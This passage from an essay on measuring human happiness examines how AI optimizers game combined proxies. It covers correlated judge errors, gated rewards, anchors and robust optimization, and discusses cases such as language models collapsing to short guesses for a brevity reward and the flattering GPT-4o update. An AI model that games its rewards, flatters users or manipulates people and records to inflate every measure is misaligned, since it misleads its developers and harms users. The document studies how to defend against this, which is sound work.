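The evidence that such a system works under pressure does not carry over to AI. Farmers have limited time and money, and assessors seldom visit. In *Simplified Internal Audits of the Welfare Quality Protocol in Dairy Farms*, a study of seven farms, the two audits were 52 days apart on average. An AI system could try thousands of variations in that time and find every threshold in the scoring rule. Even without anyone exploiting the rule, the drinkers dominated the score, which Heath and colleagues traced to the aggregation itself.

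Even a farmer could easily exploit the scoring. Assessors arrange their visits in advance, and scrubbing the drinkers on the morning of a visit could raise the thirst score from 32 to 100. On a farm with a hunger score of 60, the score for good feeding would then rise from about 35 to 71, even if the cows had drunk dirty water for the rest of the year.

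## Combining happiness measures so that they resist gaming

Welfare assessors rely on several indicators because the indicators are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason. Whether a set of happiness measures gains from its size depends on how far the same holds for them. Suppose each of J proxies equals a person's true happiness plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two proxies have an average correlation of r. The error of the average then has variance

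Variance = s² × (1/J + r × (J − 1)/J)

As J grows, the first term disappears and the second approaches r. What remains is *common-mode error*, an error that all the proxies share and that averaging therefore cannot remove. The formula also gives the effective number of proxies, meaning how many proxies with unrelated errors would produce an equally accurate average:

Effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

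If five proxies have errors that correlate at r = 0.6, the error variance of their average is 0.68 s², and the effective number of independent proxies is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more proxies of the same kind helps little, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Two proxies with an error correlation of 0.1 have a higher effective number, about 1.8. The correlation r is between the proxies' errors, not their scores, since two good measures of happiness will agree most of the time because both are right.

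### How much a panel loses in practice

Developers often use panels of AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent such judges are. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96.

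The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0 percent of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Established methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

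More encouragingly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if a developer averages n reward models, the trained system approaches the one that a perfect reward would produce, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But they assume that the models' errors average out to zero, and they leave shared bias to future work. Their result is compatible with Kohli's because the errors of Kohli's judges don't average out to zero.

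Searching over more options makes the remaining error worse. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that when a system picks the highest-scoring of K options, and very large errors are rare enough, the winner's score overstates its true value on average by at most √(2v × ln K), where v is the variance of the error in the averaged score. With 1,000 options, the limit is about 3.1 s for the five correlated proxies above and 1.7 s for five independent ones.

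### Errors that happiness measures share

The experiments on happiness measures point to several causes that can shift different measures in the same direction, but they do not give a value for r.

| Cause | Measures it can raise together |
|---|---|
| Arousal | Heart rate, skin conductance, viewing time |
| Wanting | Clicks, viewing time, return visits, smiles of anticipation, some brain signals |
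| Flattery | Satisfaction ratings, trust, intended reuse |
| Politeness and company | Ratings, smiles |
| Direct interference, such as a stimulant drug or altered records | Potentially all of them |

A cliffhanger raises arousal and wanting at once, so combining wristband data, viewing time and return visits would give a developer little more evidence than one of those measures alone.

The last row describes the most serious problem. In everyday data, hardly anyone is affected by something that raises every measure, so the errors look only weakly related. A system that searches hard enough may find such an influence because it raises every measure. The r that a developer estimates beforehand can therefore be much lower than the r once the system starts optimizing.

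### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

A natural safeguard is to have the system act only when its measures agree. Afrin and Shihab show why this can fail. Split each proxy's error into a part c that all the proxies share and a part u that belongs to that proxy alone. Then

Variance of the average's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Disagreement among the proxies does not depend on c, the error they share. Take five proxies whose errors each have a variance of 1. If 0.6 of that variance is shared, the average's error has a variance of 0.68 and the disagreement is 0.32. If none of it is shared, the variance of the average's error falls to 0.2 and the disagreement rises to 0.8, so the set that disagrees more is the more accurate one.

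No statistic can detect an error that all the measures share from the scores alone. Suppose five measures all give an evening of online gambling 8 out of 10. The person's enjoyment may have been 8, or it may have been 3 with every measure 5 points too high. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result and conclude that finding a shared error requires either outside evidence or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

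### Anchors

An *anchor* is a trusted measure, obtained in a different way from the others, that a developer uses to check them. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried one on Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, with data from millions of users. Twitter let people press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet. The researchers assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet, then calculated how strongly each of the other behaviors indicated value.

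The method places three conditions on an anchor. It must carry information about value whatever else the user did, it must not cause the user's other behaviors, and its meaning must not depend on what the user did beforehand. Pressing "favorite" would be a poor anchor because people also do it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely.

From a starting probability of 0.5 that the user valued a tweet, a click raised the estimate to 0.65, watching a video to 0.77 and replying to 0.93. An earlier version of the model had put a click at 0.32, which would make clicking a sign of dislike. People often click on a notification to find out whether they want to see less of such things, and the estimates became plausible only after the researchers included this in the model. They judged the estimates by their plausibility and did not compare them with what users said they valued. Pressing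 the button to see less of something is also a considered rejection, so it is better evidence of reflective preference than of liking.

If someone gives the anchor rating on a bad day, every proxy will seem too high, and the anchor's error will look exactly like a common-mode error in the proxies. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two anchors whose errors are unrelated. Let e be the error of the combined proxies, and let a₁ and a₂ be the errors of the anchors. Squaring the gap between the proxies and one anchor gives, on average, Var(e) + Var(a₁). Multiplying the gap from the first anchor by the gap from the second gives, on average, Var(e) alone, because the terms containing the anchors' errors average to zero.

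For happiness, the two anchors might be an interview some weeks later and an account from a close friend. Their errors would have to be unrelated, but a persuasive assistant could influence both. When Afrin and Shihab compared two AI judges from different families as anchors, the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on math problems and at −0.21 on open-ended requests, which are closer to questions about happiness. The method also needs a lot of data. On the one real task where they tried to get a guarantee from it, they had 80 pairs of answers but estimated they would need about 100,000.

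### Crediting a measure only when a trusted one is satisfied

A developer with a trusted measure still has to decide how to combine it with other measures. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Both are reasonable goals, but brevity is much easier to achieve. A model that guesses gets the brevity reward every time, while a model that works through the problem might get the correctness reward 40 percent of the time. If the two rewards count equally and neither approach gets both, guessing averages 1 point per answer and working averages 0.4. Li and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of training, that under any rule that treats the rewards alike and gives credit for achieving only one of them, the language model will end up favoring the easier reward, even if it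 starts out favoring the harder one.

Their alternative is a *gate*, which credits the secondary reward S only when the trusted reward T is satisfied:

Reward = T × (1 + λS) / (1 + λ)

T and S are each 0 or 1, and λ sets how much the secondary reward matters. The table compares the gate at λ = 1 with two simpler rules.

| What the answer achieves | Average | Minimum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
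| Only the secondary reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the trusted reward | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the results were as follows.

| Training reward | Problems solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
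| Gate | 58.1% | 175 |

The average and the minimum both produced a model that gave bare guesses. The minimum does not reward a guess for being short, but it also gives no credit for a correct long answer. Most of the model's early correct answers were probably long, so a lucky guess may have been the easiest way to earn any reward. The gate kept most of the gain in correctness and shortened the answers by 44 percent.

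Lowering the weight of the secondary reward did not reliably prevent gaming. In another experiment, the secondary reward went to any answer that was a negative number, right or wrong. With weights of 0.9 on the main reward and 0.1 on the secondary one, Qwen3-4B still solved 61.6 percent of the problems, but a smaller model gave negative answers almost every time and solved 4 percent. Smaller weights often only delayed the collapse. The flattering GPT-4o update may be a similar case, since OpenAI reports that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own.

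These results come from training language models, and applying them to happiness is an inference. A program can check whether a math answer is correct, but nothing checks liking as reliably, and a gate is only as reliable as the measure that controls it. Li and colleagues choose the trusted reward by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least. Their theory is that shortcuts require strange new behavior. This method picked correctness every time in their experiments. It might choose badly for happiness, because language models already tend to flatter people. Training on satisfaction ratings could raise the score with little change to the model, and the method would then pick the ratings as the trusted reward.

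Users also want brevity for its own sake, which is not true of engagement. There is little reason to reward engagement, even behind a gate, except that data on it are plentiful. Using an anchor to work out what clicks and replies indicate, as on Twitter, takes advantage of the data without rewarding the system for producing more clicks.

### Testing the combinations

The options below and their scores, from 0 to 10, are invented to show what makes each rule fail. "After a break" means the person rates the experience after stopping for a month.

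| Option | Engagement | Arousal | Rating right after | Rating a month later | Rating after a break | True enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly dinner with friends | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Series full of cliffhangers | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Flattering chatbot | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Daily talk persuading the user that life is good | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

| Rule | What the system picks | What defeats the rule |
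|---|---|---|
| Average of engagement, arousal and the immediate rating | The series | Wanting and arousal, which rise together |
| Minimum of the same three | The series | Anything that raises all three moderately |
| Engagement, if the immediate rating is at least 7 | The series | An experience that just passes the gate |
| Engagement, if the immediate and month-later ratings are at least 7 | The daily talk | Persuasion that the assistant keeps renewing |
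| Engagement, if all three ratings are at least 7 | The dinner | Lasting changes in how the person judges |

Under the minimum, a bad option that scores fairly well on every measure can beat a good option that is weak on one. The dinner loses to the series because it is not exciting. The Choquet integral, which Welfare Quality uses to limit how far one score can make up for another, would not help if it treated the three measures alike, because the series' lowest, middle and highest scores are all higher than the dinner's. Afrin and Shihab also found little difference between such rules. When they used five AI judges to pick the best of 32 answers to each math problem, the average of the judges' scores chose a correct answer 10.0 percent of the time and the minimum 10.8 percent, a difference well within chance. About 37 percent of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32,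 so both rules usually missed a correct answer when there was one. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, and results for a better one might differ.

Making engagement conditional on liking works better, but a fixed threshold gives no reward for enjoyment above it. If the threshold is 7, the system can raise its score by letting enjoyment fall from 10 to 7 in exchange for a little more engagement, much as a farmer can move up a welfare class without helping the sickest cows. Multiplying the trusted measure by the secondary one, as the gate's formula does, keeps some reward for enjoyment above the threshold, but engagement could still outweigh it if λ is large.

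Delayed ratings reveal which experiences pleased people only briefly. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". Delayed ratings also slow learning, since a system may wait a month for each one. A developer will be tempted to train a model to predict the delayed rating from what happens on the first day, but that prediction is a new proxy with its own errors.

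Asking users to rate their happiness after a break from the assistant removes the effect of whatever it does daily to keep the rating up. Persuasion faded over several months in the experiments on political attitudes, so a month's break may be too short. Breaks also introduce errors, because people may feel worse for a while after stopping something they had grown used to. The sadness at parting in Kirk and colleagues' trial shows how easily a question about a missing chatbot can measure attachment instead of happiness. It is better to ask people how their days are going than how much they miss the product, and to compare them with people who never used it. Developers would also have to assign the breaks at random, because if users chose for themselves, those with the strongest cravings would be the least likely to take one.

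A held-out measure can test any of these combinations, but the test helps only if someone acts on the result. Expert testers provided a check of this sort on the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI overruled them and released it. They were also poorly prepared. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, they were told to focus on tone and style but were given no explicit instructions about sycophancy.

A held-out measure becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers train 20 versions of an assistant and release the one that scores best on the held-out measure, they are optimizing for that measure, even though it never appeared in training. Its errors then favor the version they release. Developers can slow this down by using the measure rarely, setting the pass mark in advance and replacing the measure from time to time.

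### Limiting the search

A developer can keep an imperfect target and restrict how far the system moves from a *reference policy*, such as the behavior of an existing assistant that people already find acceptable. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, add a worst-case assumption to this restriction. They assume they know only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of ρ under the reference policy, and they choose the policy that does best against the worst true reward that fits this correlation.

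The guaranteed improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is

Guaranteed gain = ρ × G − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D² − G²)

G is how much the policy gains on the proxy, also in standard deviations, and D measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The result is positive only when G is greater than D × √(1 − ρ²). The more weakly the proxy correlates with the goal, the more the policy has to gain on the proxy for each unit it moves from the reference.

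The formula can be applied to the earlier example, in which 2 percent of options are hooks that raise wanting and lower liking. Wanting and liking have a correlation of 0.54 there, and a random choice can serve as the reference. For a system that picks the most wanted of N options, D is (N − 1)/√(2N − 1). With 7 options, the gain in wanting is 1.42, above the 1.40 that the guarantee requires. With 8 options, the gain is 1.51, below the required 1.52, so the guarantee no longer holds. The person would still be better off than with a random choice until the system searched roughly 30 options. A developer who followed the guarantee would therefore lose some benefit by stopping early, but would stop well before the harm began.

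Liu and colleagues tested their method in five settings, including language-model training and simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management. It did better in the worst case than an earlier method that only penalized distance from the reference policy. In the language-model test, a set of reward models without this protection improved only slightly on the reference policy.

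The method has three weaknesses as a safeguard for happiness. First, the guarantee covers only behavior that the reference policy sometimes shows, because the correlation gives no information about the rest. If the existing assistant has never suggested joining a choir, the system must treat that suggestion as possibly terrible. Second, if the reference policy flatters users, the new policy inherits the flattery. Third, nobody has a principled way to choose ρ when the true reward is unknown. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, and the chosen value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the settings.

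### Uncertainty about the goal

A system could also weigh several interpretations of its measures by their probability instead of assuming the worst one. Suppose it assigns an 80 percent chance that someone's long viewing sessions reflect enjoyment and a 20 percent chance that they reflect a compulsion. Another long session would be worth 10 in the first case and −20 in the second, and a quiet evening would be worth 5 in both. The session's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the system should suggest the quiet evening. A system that used only the more likely interpretation would suggest the session.

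Asking the person first would be better still. If the answer were reliable, the system could suggest the session if the person would enjoy it and the quiet evening otherwise, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. Uncertainty therefore gives the system a reason to ask, which a system that maximizes viewing time lacks. But the answer is a self-report, and someone with a compulsion may sincerely deny it. The approach also fails if the correct interpretation is missing from the list, since no evidence can then lead the system to it.

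### Whether any finite list can survive a strong optimizer

Critics can argue that every combination above ends in a single number or a fixed set of tests, and that a strong enough optimizer will find whatever is left out. The proof by Skalse and colleagues that useful proxies are rarely unhackable supports them. A combination of proxies is itself a proxy, so the result still applies unless the combination happens to be perfect. An optimizer that can change the person or the records directly can also raise every measure at once, so the scores will agree despite the gaming.

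One reply is that real systems search a limited range of policies and may never find a bad one with a high score. Adding measures that work differently from one another also makes such policies rarer. This argument is good when the system is weak, but it becomes less convincing as the system gets better at searching.

Another reply is that developers can add a measure to the list whenever they discover a new failure, similar to Neth's strategy of replacing a proxy once true value begins to fall. This works for failures that people notice and can reverse, such as a dull month of recommendations, but it works badly for a sensitized craving, which can last for years, or for a change in people's standards that also alters how they judge the system.

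A third possibility is to restrict what the system may do, for example by forbidding it to give drugs, choose when to ask for ratings or alter the records. A proxy can be safe when the options are few and known, as with Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot. A film service that recommends from a catalog comes fairly close to this condition, because people can review the catalog and the service cannot invent new ways to influence viewers. A general assistant does not, because it can write any message, and nobody can list in advance which messages would raise every measure without making the person happier.
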